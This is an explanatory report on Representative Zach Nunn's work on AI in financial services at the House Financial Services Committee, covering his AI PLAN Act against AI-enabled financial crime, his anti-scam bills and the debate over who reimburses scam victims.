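# Zach Nunn on AI in Financial Services at House Financial Services Committee Hearings

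## Nunn, the committee and the use of AI in finance

Zach Nunn, a Republican, has represented Iowa's 3rd congressional district, which includes Des Moines, in the US House of Representatives since January 2023. He sits on the House Financial Services Committee, which writes banking, securities and housing-finance law and questions the agencies that enforce it. Artificial intelligence (AI) has become a regular subject there because banks use it to catch fraud, lenders use it to assess borrowers and criminals use it to get past the banks' defenses. Nunn's bill on the subject, the AI PLAN Act, would require a federal strategy against the use of AI in financial crime.

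Nunn will leave the committee when his term ends in January 2027. Sarah Trone Garriott, a Democratic state senator, defeated him in the election of November 3, 2026. The Associated Press declared her the winner in *Democrat Sarah Trone Garriott wins election to U.S. House* (2026). The current Congress also ends in January 2027, and any bill that has not become law by then lapses.

### Career and committee seats

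Nunn came to politics from military intelligence and cybersecurity. His congressional office's *Biography* lists almost two decades in the US Air Force, including reconnaissance flights off the coasts of Russia and China as an airborne intelligence officer and three deployments to the Middle East. He also worked at the White House as director of cybersecurity on the National Security Council. In 2021 he commanded an intelligence squadron of the Iowa Air National Guard, and his office now lists him as a colonel in the Air Force Reserve. He served in the Iowa legislature from 2015 until he entered Congress.

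Nunn did not name AI as a priority when he joined the committee. In his office's statement, *Congressman Zach Nunn Selected for House Financial Services Committee* (2023), he promised to work on rebuilding the economy, countering China's influence and giving Americans back control of their personal financial data. He also pointed to Des Moines as a center of insurance and finance.

Subcommittees hold many of the committee's hearings, so which witnesses a member can question depends largely on his subcommittee seats. For the Congress of 2023 and 2024, the House Financial Services Committee's resolution *Electing Majority Members to the subcommittees of the Committee on Financial Services* (2023) gave Nunn two seats, one on Capital Markets and one on National Security, Illicit Finance, and International Financial Institutions. He did not sit on the subcommittee that covered financial technology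 until January 2025, when the new chairman, French Hill of Arkansas, assigned him to it under its new name, the Subcommittee on Digital Assets, Financial Technology, and Artificial Intelligence. The House Financial Services Committee's *Chairman Hill Announces Subcommittee Vice Chairs and Member Assignments* (2025) also lists him as vice chair of the national security subcommittee and again as a member of Capital Markets.

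### How a hearing works

A hearing gives members testimony on the record. An official who makes a commitment to the committee that writes the agency's statutes has some reason to keep it, and members can quote it the next time that official appears. The hearing itself does not change the law or bind an agency. To do either, members need a bill, a markup (a committee meeting to amend the bill and vote on sending it to the full House), votes in both chambers and, normally, the president's signature.

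*Fostering Financial Innovation* (2024), the House Financial Services Committee's printed record of a fintech subcommittee hearing on December 5, 2023, shows how these hearings usually run. The chairman and the senior Democrat opened with statements of four and five minutes. Six agency officials then had five minutes each to present their testimony, and their longer written statements went into the record.

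Under House rules, each member then has five minutes for questions and answers, with the parties normally alternating. Members can send further questions in writing afterwards, and the appendix to the December 2023 record includes the agencies' replies.

The full committee had 52 members at that point, so a complete round of questions would have taken more than four hours. A junior member like Nunn could wait a long time for one short exchange, and had to choose one or two points to raise. His questions are therefore good evidence of what he thought worth asking about, but weaker evidence of what he would do about it. His silence on a topic at a given hearing is no evidence of his view.

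### Which agency supervises what

Four agencies, the banking regulators, supervise banks and credit unions. For a bank, the division of work depends mostly on its charter:

- The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) charters and supervises national banks.
- The Federal Reserve supervises state-chartered banks that have joined the Federal Reserve System, along with the holding companies that own banks.
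- The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) supervises the remaining state-chartered banks that it insures. It also insures deposits at the banks the other two supervise.
- The National Credit Union Administration (NCUA) supervises federal credit unions and insures deposits at most credit unions.

On December 1, 2026, the officials in charge of this supervision appeared before the committee together. The House Financial Services Committee Democrats' *Oversight of Prudential Regulators* lists them as Federal Reserve vice chair for supervision Michelle Bowman, Comptroller Jonathan Gould, FDIC chairman Travis Hill and NCUA chairman John Crews.

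The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes and enforces consumer protection rules, and it examines banks with more than $10 billion in assets and many nonbank lenders. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees the securities markets. The Treasury Department's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network collects the reports that banks must file on suspicious transactions.

None of these agencies licenses AI itself, but their examiners review the software a bank uses as part of examining its lending or fraud controls.

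### How banks and lenders use AI

Most of the AI in finance is machine learning, software that finds patterns in past data instead of following rules written by hand. It is older than generative AI, which produces text, images or sound and includes the chatbots that brought AI to public attention. In July 2024 the staff of the House Financial Services Committee published *AI Innovation Explored*, a report on how the financial industry uses both kinds.

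Fraud detection is among the most common uses of AI in finance. The software builds a profile of each customer's normal spending and flags transactions that do not fit. If someone who buys groceries and fuel in Des Moines every week sends several thousand dollars to a new account overseas in the middle of the night, the bank can hold the payment and call the customer. A small bank has too few transactions to train such a model well, so it may buy one that a vendor has trained on payments from around the world.

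In credit decisions, a model estimates how likely an applicant is to repay. A conventional credit score is of little use for a person who has never had a loan or a credit card, but a machine-learning model can also use years of on-time rent and utility payments. One lender told committee members that with AI underwriting it approved 40 percent more loans to Black and Hispanic borrowers than it would have with traditional scores. Another company reported a 177 percent increase in approvals for Black applicants. Industry participants said AI had not increased lending risk, but the staff report gives no default rates alongside the claim, and more approvals help borrowers only if they can repay. Participants added that in many cases the model produces only a risk score and a person at the lender makes the decision.

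Customer service is the use of AI in finance that most people will have encountered. One institution's virtual assistant handled over 60 percent of incoming calls from start to finish, compared with 25 percent for its previous system, and suggested replies to staff on the rest. Members worried about customers getting stuck in a loop of voice prompts and never reaching a person.

Compliance is a less visible use of AI. Federal law requires banks to monitor for money laundering and report suspicious activity. In 2024, most monitoring systems still used fixed rules, such as flagging any transfer above a set amount. These rules also flag many innocent customers. A machine learning system can compare the amount with the customer's history and the pattern of related payments. One firm said AI had cut its false alarms on suspicious activity by 75 percent.

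All of these figures come from companies and lenders describing their own results, and the staff report includes them without the underlying data. They show what the industry was telling Congress but don't establish how well the tools work across thousands of banks. The staff also wrote that it was unclear how many institutions had truly built AI into their compliance programs.

Banks were slower to adopt generative AI. Donna Murphy of the OCC told the fintech subcommittee in December 2023 that national banks were approaching it cautiously and that its use was not widespread. At the 2024 meetings, many firms said they kept it out of customer-facing services because it sometimes produced false information.

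### The AI Working Group

The July 2024 report came from the AI Working Group, set up in January 2024 by Patrick McHenry, then the committee's chairman, and Maxine Waters, its senior Democrat. French Hill and the Massachusetts Democrat Stephen Lynch led the group, according to the ABA Banking Journal, the magazine of the American Bankers Association. The group had six members from each party, and Nunn was one of the Republicans. He therefore had a formal role in the committee's AI work a year before he joined the subcommittee responsible for it.

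The group held six roundtables. Federal agencies, including the banking regulators, the SEC, the CFPB and the Treasury, attended the first two, on January 31 and February 6. Companies and consumer advocates attended the other four, which covered capital markets on March 22, housing and insurance on April 11, banks and nonbank lenders on May 1, and national security and illicit finance on May 16. Some members also visited AI researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

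The agencies broadly agreed that existing rules apply whether a person or a machine makes the decision. The CFPB, for example, said that a lender that uses AI to turn someone down and cannot explain why violates the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the federal law against discrimination in lending. Some agencies said they could manage with their existing powers, while others thought new legislation could help or expected gaps to appear as the technology spread. Several also said they had trouble hiring technical staff on their budgets.

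The Federal Reserve raised the risk that many institutions relying on the same few outside providers could all make the same mistake at once. Its representatives called this a "monoculture of models", and no single bank can see the problem from the inside. Capital markets participants had a precedent in the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading firms with similar algorithms sold at the same moment and helped push the stock market down by 9 percent within minutes.

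The May 16 roundtable was closest to the subjects of Nunn's national security subcommittee. One company told members that attacks on financial institutions using deepfakes (AI-generated audio, video or images impersonating a real person) had risen 450 percent in a year. Another said its own AI caught 94 percent of faked voices. Small banks looked like the weak point because many lacked the money and staff for such tools, and a criminal who got into one might be able to reach larger institutions through shared systems. Panelists also partly blamed regulators. Banks hesitated to replace old monitoring systems without a sign of approval, and the Treasury had not yet proposed a rule on when they could do so, as a recent anti-money-laundering law required.

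The report ends with six recommendations, which the staff called "takeaways". The committee should:

- take a leading role in overseeing the adoption of AI in finance and housing;
- make sure regulators enforce existing law, including anti-discrimination law, and look for gaps in it;
- see that regulators have the tools to oversee new AI products, and explore the idea of a chief AI officer at each agency;
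- keep working on reform of data privacy law;
- study the effect on jobs with the regulators;
- protect American leadership in AI, including through work with foreign regulators.

Republicans and Democrats could both accept almost everything here. They can agree to look for gaps in the law while disagreeing about whether any exist, and the staff attached no draft bill. The law firm Mintz (2024) concluded that the committee was likely to increase its oversight but very unlikely to pass AI legislation before that Congress ended.

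The report shows that Nunn belonged to the group, but little else about him. The staff wrote the recommendations for both parties, and their account of the discussions credits remarks only to "one Member" or "Members", so no statement in the report can be attributed to him.

### Hearings from 2024 to 2026

The committee held a public hearing on AI on July 23, 2024, five days after the report's release, and described the hearing as building on the group's work (House Financial Services Committee, 2024). Under Hill, the full committee returned to the subject on December 10, 2025. *From Principles to Policy* (House Financial Services Committee, 2025), the staff memo for that hearing, lists witnesses from Google Cloud, Nasdaq, Zillow, the security company Palo Alto Networks and the consumer group Public Citizen. *Delivering for American Consumers* (House Financial Services Committee, 2026) is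 the memo for a fintech hearing in January 2026.

AI also came up at hearings that were nominally about other things. The clearest case is the Treasury secretary's appearance in September 2026, which Williams (2026) reported under the headline *Amid protesters and a midterm, AI dominates Bessent hearing*. The banking regulators appeared twice in 2026, in June and December. Heltman (2026) covered the June hearing live for the trade newspaper American Banker in *Bank prudential regulators House testimony*.

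The table lists the main hearings related to AI, fraud or financial technology. Nunn's January 2025 assignments gave him a seat on every panel listed for 2025 and 2026 except the Financial Institutions Subcommittee. These seats entitled him to ask questions, but they don't show that he attended.

| Date | Held by | Title or subject |
|---|---|---|
| July 23, 2024 | Full committee | AI in financial services and housing |
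| December 10, 2025 | Full committee | From Principles to Policy: Enabling 21st Century AI Innovation in Financial Services |
| January 13, 2026 | Digital Assets, Financial Technology, and AI Subcommittee | Delivering for American Consumers: A Review of FinTech Innovations and Regulations |
| March 5, 2026 | Financial Institutions Subcommittee | Fighting Fraud on the Front Lines |
| March 26, 2026 | Digital Assets, Financial Technology, and AI Subcommittee | Innovation at the Speed of Markets: How Regulators Keep Pace with Technology |
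| May 19, 2026 | National Security Subcommittee | Modernizing the BSA (Bank Secrecy Act) for Financial Crime in the 21st Century |
| May 20, 2026 | Digital Assets, Financial Technology, and AI Subcommittee | Partnering for Innovation: How Bank-Fintech Collaborations Enhance Financial Infrastructure |
| June 4, 2026 | Full committee | Testimony of the banking regulators |
| September 15, 2026 | Full committee | Testimony of Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent |
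| December 1, 2026 | Full committee | Oversight of Prudential Regulators |

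## Nunn's AI PLAN Act and the threat of AI-enabled financial crime

Nunn's best-documented position on AI in finance is that the federal government needs one coordinated strategy against foreign adversaries who misuse it. He believes these adversaries, above all China, use AI to defraud Americans, spread misinformation and manipulate markets. He also wants the United States to keep its lead in AI. The AI PLAN Act is his attempt to put that position into law.

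He described the threat in similar terms in 2025 and 2026, but by 2026 he spoke of it as already under way. On the day he introduced the bill, Bloomberg Law's *Bipartisan Bill Targets AI-Driven Finance Fraud by China, Russia* (2025) quoted him saying that AI held tremendous opportunity but "also a ton of risk", namely the risk that the Chinese Communist Party, North Korea, Russia and Iran would use it for misinformation, fraud and other crimes. Fourteen months later, in his office's *Nunn Bills to Protect Retirees from Fraud, Combat AI Threats* (2026), he said that "foreign adversaries like China are weaponizing artificial intelligence" and that his bill would counter them "while keeping the United States at the forefront of AI innovation".

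Nunn gave no examples in the 2026 statement, and the evidence for it is strongest on fraud. In July 2026 the Republican majority on the House Financial Services Committee (2026) published a report on fraud and scams, based on hearings, staff interviews and three roundtables with companies, police and regulators. It describes as many as 150 "scam centers", mostly in Southeast Asian countries such as Burma, Laos and Cambodia, where up to 300,000 trafficked workers contact Americans by text, phone and social media. AI lets these operations write fluent, personal messages in bulk and clone the voices of victims' relatives. Criminals have also used deepfake videos to persuade corporate finance departments to wire money, in one case $25 million.

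The link to foreign governments is weaker. The Republicans mainly blamed transnational criminal organizations. They added that American adversaries, "including those in China, Russia, and North Korea", were working to exploit the schemes. They also said that many scam centers operate in special economic zones that China created, with little oversight from the host country. That is a serious charge against Beijing, but it falls short of saying that China directs the scams. Nunn's claim that China uses AI to manipulate financial markets has the least support, since his statement cited no incident.

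### What the bill would require

Nunn introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Practices, Logistics, Actions, and Necessities Act* (H.R. 2152) in the U.S. House of Representatives on March 14, 2025, with Jim Himes, a Connecticut Democrat, as the original cosponsor. As introduced, the bill is only a few pages long. It opens with a "sense of Congress", a statement of opinion with no legal force, that the use of AI in financial crime by "adversarial actors" is a significant risk to national and economic security.

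The text of the AI PLAN Act names no country, although Nunn has said a lot about China. Its operative provisions apply regardless of who commits the crime, so they would cover a voice-cloning gang in Ohio as well as one in Cambodia.

The work would go to three cabinet members, the secretaries of the Treasury, Homeland Security and Commerce. Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, and every year after that, they would have to send Congress a joint report containing:

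- a description of the policies and procedures that agencies share for defending American markets, people and businesses, and global supply chains, against the use of AI in financial crime;
- an itemized list of tools and other resources that could be put to use immediately;
- an itemized list of what federal agencies still need, including staff and technology, with budget estimates.

The secretaries would have 90 days after each report to send Congress recommendations for new legislation and for best practices to help businesses and government bodies reduce the risk and respond to incidents. If the president signed the bill on the last day of 2026, the first report would be due at the end of June 2027 and the first recommendations at the end of September. The bill sets no end date for the reporting.

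Each report would have to consider six risks: deepfakes, voice cloning, synthetic identities, "false flags and false signals that disrupt market operations", foreign election interference, and "overall digital fraud". Synthetic identities are invented people, often built from a mix of real and false personal data, that criminals use to open accounts or take out loans. The category of false flags and signals would cover, for example, a fake video of a chief executive announcing a bankruptcy. "Overall digital fraud" is broad enough to include most of the fraud that banks see.

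While preparing the report, the three secretaries would have to consult six other officials:

- the attorney general;
- the chairman of the Federal Reserve;
- the chairman of the SEC;
- the US trade representative;
- the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops technical standards;
- the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls.

Trade and export-control officials rarely handle bank fraud, but their inclusion on the list fits Nunn's view of the problem as one of national security. The list omits the CFPB and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which received more than 3 million consumer fraud reports in 2025.

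### How the text changed

Nunn had a draft of the AI PLAN Act in early 2024, during the previous Congress, with no cosponsor named. It already included the three departments, both deadlines and the six risks. He made three changes before introducing the bill in 2025. He added the list of tools ready for immediate use, which makes the report more practical, because the draft covered only what agencies lacked. He added the SEC chairman to the officials consulted, which is sensible for a bill concerned with market manipulation. He also required the reports to consider the six risks, changing the draft's "should" to "shall".

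The committee amended the bill again in May 2026. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO, 2026), which estimates the cost of legislation for Congress, described the amended version in terms that match the earlier one.

The amendment probably added a role for the FDIC, since CBO counted costs for that agency and the 2025 text does not mention it. The FDIC may now be among the agencies consulted, in which case it would advise the departments but have no new authority over banks.

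### What the bill leaves out

The AI PLAN Act would not require banks to do anything new, such as install a deepfake detector, report AI-enabled fraud separately or change how they verify customers. The 2025 text places every duty on the three secretaries. CBO found no mandate on the private sector or on state, local or tribal governments.

Regulators would gain no powers either. The Federal Reserve chairman would be consulted, but the bill does not authorize the Fed to write rules or penalize banks. A customer who lost money to a voice-cloning scam would have no new right to reimbursement or to sue. Businesses would not have to follow the best practices.

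The bill also provides no money to write the report or to meet the agency needs that the departments would estimate. CBO estimated that carrying out the bill would cost less than $500,000 a year and about $1 million in total from 2026 to 2031, if Congress appropriates the funds. That would pay for a small amount of staff time across several agencies.

The bill also leaves criminal penalties unchanged. The AI Fraud Deterrence Act, a separate proposal from the California Democrat Ted Lieu and the Florida Republican Neal Dunn, would raise penalties for financial crimes committed with AI. The law firm Steptoe lists it in its tracker of federal AI legislation.

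The 2025 text does not define AI, financial crime or misinformation, so the departments would have to decide whether a scam email polished by a chatbot counts as AI-enabled financial crime. It also treats spreading misinformation as a type of financial crime. A false rumor about a bank can be part of a fraud, but plenty of misinformation has nothing to do with money, and the text does not explain how election interference fits into a report on financial crime. The departments could spend much of a small budget on a subject that other agencies already cover.

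The bill has no provision for the other half of Nunn's position, keeping the American lead in AI. His office said the bill supports continued leadership in AI innovation. Judging by its text, the bill at most avoids hindering that leadership, since it places no restrictions on companies that develop or use AI.

### Is a plan worth having?

The best argument for the bill is that no federal agency is in charge of fighting scams. Committee Republicans relied on the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, which found that no agency had a mandate to lead this work and that there was no government-wide strategy. At least a dozen federal agencies and portals take complaints about fraud, each with its own form and jurisdiction. A bank sees the payment but not the text message that prompted it, while a phone company sees the call but not where the money went. Information is similarly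 split within government, and criminals can change their methods faster than a dozen agencies can share what they know.

Against that background, a joint report has some value. Three secretaries would have to agree on and sign one account of the threat. Congress would get a list of what agencies lack and what it would cost, which its spending committees could use. Because the report would be annual, members could also check whether the departments had done what they said they would the year before. The bill itself would cost very little. Americans reported $15.9 billion in fraud losses to the FTC in 2025, up 28 percent from the year before. That figure includes fraud that didn't involve AI, but a plan that prevented even a tiny part of the total would more than pay for itself.

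The case against the bill is that it requires only a report. It does not put any one official in charge, which was the gap GAO identified, and it has no penalty for departments that miss the deadline or send Congress an inadequate report. Nunn's office says the departments would have to develop a coordinated national strategy, and the bill's title and headings also use the word "strategy", but the clause that sets out the report's contents requires "a description of interagency policies and procedures". Departments that wanted to do the minimum could describe what they already do.

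Timing is another weakness. Voice cloning and deepfakes improve within months, and the first recommendations could arrive nine months after the bill became law. Congress would then need to pass another bill for any that required legislation.

The AI PLAN Act's effect would therefore depend on what the departments and Congress did with the first report. The bill is a reasonable and inexpensive first step, but it would do little for someone who gets a call from a cloned voice next year. It is also much narrower than the problem GAO described, which covers scams of all kinds.

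Similarly, the first of the 16 recommendations in the Republicans' own report is for coordinated task forces against fraud and scams. President Trump had set up a Task Force to Eliminate Fraud in March 2026, but it deals only with federal benefit programs. The Republicans suggested widening it or creating a similar one for financial fraud. The AI PLAN Act would not create a task force.

They urged Congress to pass Nunn's bill in their twelfth recommendation. The placement is odd because that recommendation is about understanding how banks use advanced technology to stop fraud, whereas the bill is mostly about how criminals use AI to commit it. The two overlap mainly in the list of available tools.

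*House Republicans Urge Expanded Use of AI to Combat Financial Fraud*, an article on the payments industry news site PYMNTS, cited a Nextgov/FCW report that the document appeared to have been released without input from the committee's Democrats. The endorsement is therefore a sign of support from the majority's leadership. Evidence of Democratic support has to come from the bill's sponsors and the committee vote.

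### The vote and the bill's prospects

GovInfo (2025), the federal government's publishing site, lists seven cosponsors for the AI PLAN Act, five of them Democrats. The Democrats who joined after Himes are Eugene Vindman of Virginia, Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey, Laura Gillen of New York and Kristen McDonald Rivet of Michigan. The two Republicans are Nick Begich of Alaska and Nathaniel Moran of Texas.

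On May 13, 2026, the committee approved the amended bill 52–0. At the same markup, it approved Nunn's GUARD Act, which concerns police funding for fraud investigations. America's Credit Unions' *Credit union-backed fraud, AI bills clear House committee* (2026) reported the AI PLAN Act vote and the trade group's earlier letter supporting the bill.

The unanimous vote is significant because the committee often splits by party, and no member present opposed a federal strategy against AI-enabled financial crime. But the bill avoids questions that divide members and industries, such as who should bear the loss when a customer falls for a scam. Credit unions could support it without taking on any new cost. The vote is therefore weak evidence that the same members would back whatever the departments recommend.

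The committee formally reported the bill to the full House on June 24, 2026, making it available for a floor vote. The reported version of the act (2026) has the same seven cosponsors. Neither chamber appears to have voted on it since. *US Federal House Bill HB2152*, from the bill tracker LegiPlex, shows no Senate companion. The GUARD Act is further along in the Senate, where the Judiciary Committee had advanced a version of it by May.

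The bill could still pass in the few weeks left. The House often handles uncontroversial bills under "suspension of the rules", a procedure that limits debate, blocks floor amendments and requires a two-thirds majority. The bill's 52 to 0 committee vote makes it a good candidate for this. The Senate would then have to pass the same text, most quickly by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Leaders could also attach the bill to a larger one that must pass by year's end. Its sponsor has just lost his seat, and either route needs someone to make a minor bill a priority in a crowded December.

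If the bill lapses when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, the unanimous vote does not carry over. A member of the next Congress could introduce the same text, but it would get a new number and start again in committee. One of Nunn's cosponsors or someone new would have to sponsor it.

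## Protecting bank customers from scams

Nunn's work to protect consumers from fraud has focused mostly on catching criminals and stopping fraudulent payments. He has introduced or co-led three bills on scams. The GUARD Act would help local police trace stolen money, the STOP Senior Fraud Act would let banks hold suspicious transfers, and the TRAPS Act would set up a federal task force. He also cosponsors the Preventing Deep Fake Scams Act, which would create a task force on AI in finance. None of the four bills would require banks to repay customers who fall for scams.

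These three bills would apply to phone scams whether or not the caller used a cloned voice, but unlike the AI PLAN Act, they are not specifically about AI. The TRAPS and STOP Senior Fraud texts do not mention AI, and the main technology in the GUARD Act is blockchain tracing.

Iowans lost $96 million to fraud in 2025, according to FBI figures that Nunn's office cited. That was over $44 million, or about 85 percent, more than in 2024. Americans reported $16.6 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI for 2024, up 33 percent, according to American Banker's *Inside the $16.6B fight to stop America's scam epidemic*. Reddick (2026) reported in *House passes bill to equip local law enforcement with scam-fighting tools* that losses involving cryptocurrency alone reached a record $11.4 billion in 2025.

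Many victims never report a scam, so the true losses are higher. AARP, which lobbies for older Americans, put total losses at nearly $200 billion a year in *Lawmakers* (2026), a letter for supporters to send to Congress. That is far above the reported losses, so it presumably includes an estimate of unreported losses, and it is much less certain than the reported figure.

### Helping local police follow the money

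Nunn's office argued for the GUARD Act in *Nunn Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Protect Iowa Retirees from Scams* (2025), saying that many scams are too small for federal agents to take on and too complicated for local police. In his office's *Fighting Against Fraud* (2026), Nunn described a central Iowa man who lost $164,000 to someone posing as a romantic partner. Investigators could not recover any of the money.

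The bill would let police spend money from five existing Justice Department grant programs on fraud cases. They could hire analysts, train officers, buy tracing software and appoint a contact for banks to call. Federal agencies could also help them with blockchain tracing.

A blockchain is a public ledger that shows which wallets sent and received cryptocurrency but not their owners' names. Tracing software follows the coins from wallet to wallet until they reach an exchange, a company that trades cryptocurrency and usually has to know who its customers are. Police can then seek a court order to freeze the account. Nunn's office pointed to a November 2023 case in which the Justice Department used this method to freeze about $225 million linked to a Southeast Asian syndicate. The syndicate ran "pig butchering" scams, in which criminals build a victim's trust over weeks or months before proposing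 a fake investment.

The GUARD Act expands what existing grants can pay for, so a sheriff who uses one to hire a fraud analyst may have less for whatever the grant funded before. According to the bill tracker PRIA, agencies would have to report within a year what they spent and how the work changed local fraud statistics. Those reports would provide some evidence on whether the tradeoff is worthwhile.

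This bill has advanced the furthest of the four. The House passed it 414 to 7 on September 15, 2026. The Senate Judiciary Committee had approved a companion bill in February, according to *Gillibrand Statement on GUARD Act Passing Out Of Committee* (2026), from the Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand. The full Senate does not appear to have voted on either version.

### Letting banks hold a payment

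The STOP Senior Fraud Act would address fraud before the money leaves the bank. Don Davis, a North Carolina Democrat, introduced it with Nunn on July 14, 2026. In *Davis, Nunn Introduce Bill to Protect Seniors from Fraud* (Office of Rep. Don Davis, 2026), Nunn said bankers have to watch seniors wire away their savings "because they lack the authority to intervene".

The draft of the *Safeguarding Transactions to Outpace Predatory Senior Fraud Act* (2026) that Davis published would give banks that authority for three groups of customers:

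- people aged 62 or older;
- people with certain disabilities;
- people who have already reported fraud on the same account.

If the bank reasonably believes that someone is exploiting the customer, it may refuse the transaction or delay it for up to 55 days. It can extend the delay to 85 days if an internal review supports the suspicion. The bank must tell everyone authorized to use the account, and a trusted contact if one is available, except anyone it suspects of the fraud. It must report the case to the police, adult protective services and a federal regulator within two business days. Staff who handle such transactions would need training.

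The hold is optional. The bill would protect the bank from liability for a delay made in good faith and in compliance with the bill, and for a good-faith decision to let the payment go through.

The bill's main drawback is its effect on customers who are not being scammed. An 85-day delay could make a house purchase fall through, and the draft gives the customer no quick appeal. Only the bank or a federal court can end the hold early. A shorter limit would still leave time to call a relative, which is often enough to stop a scam.

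PolicySoup's *H.R. 9668 (119th) Full Analysis* showed the bill still in the Financial Services Committee in August 2026. A similar bill for investors, the *Financial Exploitation Prevention Act of 2025* (2025), is much closer to becoming law. Nunn cosponsored the bill, which would let mutual funds pause suspicious withdrawals by older investors. Almazora (2026) reported in *Senate passes elder fraud bill letting mutual funds pause redemptions* that the Senate passed it by unanimous consent on November 18, 2026, and that advisor groups were pressing for the president's signature.

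### The two task forces

Nunn introduced the TRAPS Act in August 2025 with Jim Himes, his partner on the AI PLAN Act. The draft of the *Taskforce for Recognizing and Averting Payment Scams Act* (2025) on Nunn's website would give the Treasury 90 days to set up the task force, which the Treasury would chair. Nine federal bodies would join, including the four banking regulators. The CFPB and the FTC, which the AI PLAN Act leaves out, would also have seats. So would banks, a payment network, a consumer group, online platforms and victims.

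The task force would study spoofed calls, scam texts and malicious advertisements, and look at how other countries try to prevent payment scams. It would publish a report within a year, update it annually and close three years after the first report. It could recommend new laws or rules but not impose them.

AARP and the American Bankers Association both endorsed the TRAPS Act, according to *Nunn Introduces Bipartisan TRAPS Act to Combat Payment Scams and Protect Seniors*, from Rep. Zach Nunn's office. They could easily agree on the bill because it doesn't specify who pays for losses from a scam. It was still in committee in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's *TRAPS Act*.

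Congress has already asked for part of what the TRAPS Act would produce. In January 2026 the House passed a spending package, since enacted, whose explanatory statement directs the Treasury to lead a national strategy against online scams. Nunn's office, in *Nunn Secures Major Wins for Iowa Small Businesses and Scam Victims* (2026), listed this among the provisions he had led, along with a Treasury report on fraud drawn from the GUARD Act. The TRAPS Act would mainly add a temporary task force, with seats for platforms, consumer groups and victims, that issues a public report each year.

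The Preventing Deep Fake Scams Act, a narrower bill from Colorado Democrat Brittany Pettersen, would create a task force of the Treasury secretary and the heads of the banking regulators, the CFPB and the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network. Legisletter's *H.R. 1734* lists Nunn among 11 cosponsors.

The group would have a year to describe how banks and credit unions already protect customers from AI-enabled fraud, recommend best practices and propose laws or rules. It would also have to define five terms, including "generative AI" and "deep fakes". Shared definitions, which the AI PLAN Act lacks, would help agencies count the same thing. This bill singles out voice banking as a risk because criminals can clone a customer's voice from clips on social media, but it would not require any bank to stop using voice checks. Legisletter shows no action since the House referred the bill to committee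 in February 2025.

### An illustration: the cloned grandson

In January 2025, Iowa's Department of Public Safety warned of a resurgence of "grandparent scams." In a hypothetical case, a scammer calls a 74-year-old widow in Des Moines using a clone of her grandson's voice. The caller says that he has caused a car crash, that he needs $60,000 for a lawyer by that afternoon, and that she must not tell his mother.

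1. **The call.** The scammer took the grandson's voice from a video online and disguised the number. None of the four bills puts a duty on the social media company, the phone carrier or the maker of the cloning software. The two task forces might recommend one later.

2. **The bank branch.** She asks a teller to wire the money. The STOP Senior Fraud Act would act here. The teller could hold the wire and call the widow's daughter, who could reach the real grandson in a minute. But scammers coach their victims. If she says the money is for a new roof and the teller believes her, the wire goes out and the bank is protected. If she were 60, with no disability and no earlier fraud report, the bill would give the bank no power to hold it.

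3. **The receiving bank.** The money lands in the account of a "mule", someone who lets criminals use his account, and he moves it to a cryptocurrency exchange within the hour. None of the bills would stop him. The STOP Senior Fraud Act covers only accounts held by or for the three protected groups, so the second bank gains no new power over a 25-year-old mule's account, even if the pattern looks suspicious.

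4. **The blockchain.** The mule buys cryptocurrency and sends it through several wallets to an exchange overseas. The widow learns the truth that evening and calls the police. Under the GUARD Act, the department might have a trained analyst and tracing software, or help from a federal agency. They could find where the coins went. Getting them back would still depend on speed and on an exchange or foreign government willing to freeze them.

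5. **The loss.** If the police recover nothing, she asks her bank for a refund. None of the four bills entitles her to one. If the money came out of a retirement account, she may also owe income tax on it. On the same evening it passed the GUARD Act, the House passed a separate bill to end that tax.

The biggest gap in Nunn's bills is that they give no new tools to the receiving bank, the last point at which the money is still in the American banking system. The TRACE Act, a draft by the Illinois Democrat Mike Quigley, comes closer to filling this gap because it would let banks, payment networks and technology companies share fraud data. The receiving bank could then learn that others had already flagged the money mule.

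### Who pays for an authorized payment scam

The widow's case is an authorized payment scam, in which the victim is deceived into sending the money. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 generally requires a bank to refund a customer when a criminal breaks into the account and makes an electronic transfer, but the law offers little help when the criminal persuades the customer to make the transfer.

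Maxine Waters and two Democratic senators have proposed the Protecting Consumers from Payment Scams Act, which would treat a payment induced by fraud as unauthorized and split the loss evenly between the customer's bank and the recipient's bank. At the Financial Institutions Subcommittee's hearing on March 5, 2026, Adam Rust of the Consumer Federation of America argued for shared liability and said Britain had shown that it works. He also wanted Congress to extend the 1978 law to scams involving wire transfers, according to Legis1's *House Subcommittee Tackles Financial Fraud Hearing With Three Bills on Deck* (2026).

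Andy Barr, the Kentucky Republican who chaired the hearing, said that making banks refund scam victims "does not address the underlying root causes of scams" and warned that it could strain small banks and encourage customers to invent scams to claim refunds. Patrick McDade, a fraud executive at EverBank, gave the industry's fullest explanation in *Testimony of Patrick McDade* (2026). He said that a bank sees the payment but not the deception behind it, and that by then the customer often insists on sending the money. He wanted action where scams start, and cited one large platform's internal estimate that scams and fraudulent advertising brought in $16 billion, a tenth of its revenue.

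Credit unions also object that reimbursing one member takes money from the rest, because the members own the credit union. The general counsel of a Kentucky credit union made this argument in *Testimony of Kate McKune* (2026). She also expected institutions to respond by cutting back services to customers who looked risky. Her credit union had about $1.4 billion in assets and wrote off more than $300,000 in fraud losses in 2025.

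Barr and the banks are right about where most scams begin, and the Waters bill's even split would leave a social media company with nothing to pay. But banks can see more than this argument suggests. The widow's bank can see a 74-year-old sending an unusual sum to a stranger, and the mule's bank can see an account fill and empty within an hour. McDade himself listed checks on transactions and their destinations among the tools banks use. Some liability for the receiving bank in particular would give it a reason to act on these signs. Rust argued that everyone involved should have "skin in the game", which is compatible with charging platforms too.

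The committee's Oversight and Investigations Subcommittee had heard much of this at a hearing on September 18, 2025. The staff memo, *Fraud in Focus* (House Financial Services Committee, 2025), lists four witnesses, including Paul Benda, a lobbyist for the American Bankers Association, and Carla Sanchez-Adams, a lawyer at the National Consumer Law Center. Benda said that victims often trust the scammer by the time they are ready to pay. Sanchez-Adams said that Cash App users had not yet received any money under a January 2025 CFPB order, partly because the bureau had lost staff.

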